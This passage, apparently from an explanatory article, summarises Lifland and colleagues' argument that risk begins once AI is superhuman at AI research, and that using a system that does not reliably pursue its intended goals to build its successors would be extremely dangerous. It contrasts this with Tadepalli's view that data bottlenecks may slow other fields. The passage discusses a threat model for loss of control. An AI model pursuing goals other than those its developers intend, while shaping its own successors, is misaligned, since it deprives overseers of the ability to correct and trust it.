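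Lifland and colleagues think the danger begins when AI becomes superhuman at AI research, even if it is not yet superhuman at other things. They say companies are not on track to make such a system reliably pursue the goals they intend, and that using an unreliable one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They want companies to pause or slow down before that point. If progress in other fields has to wait for data, as Tadepalli thinks plausible, people would have longer to discover that a system was unreliable before AI surpassed them at everything else. But they would already be relying on a system that was better than they were at AI research.
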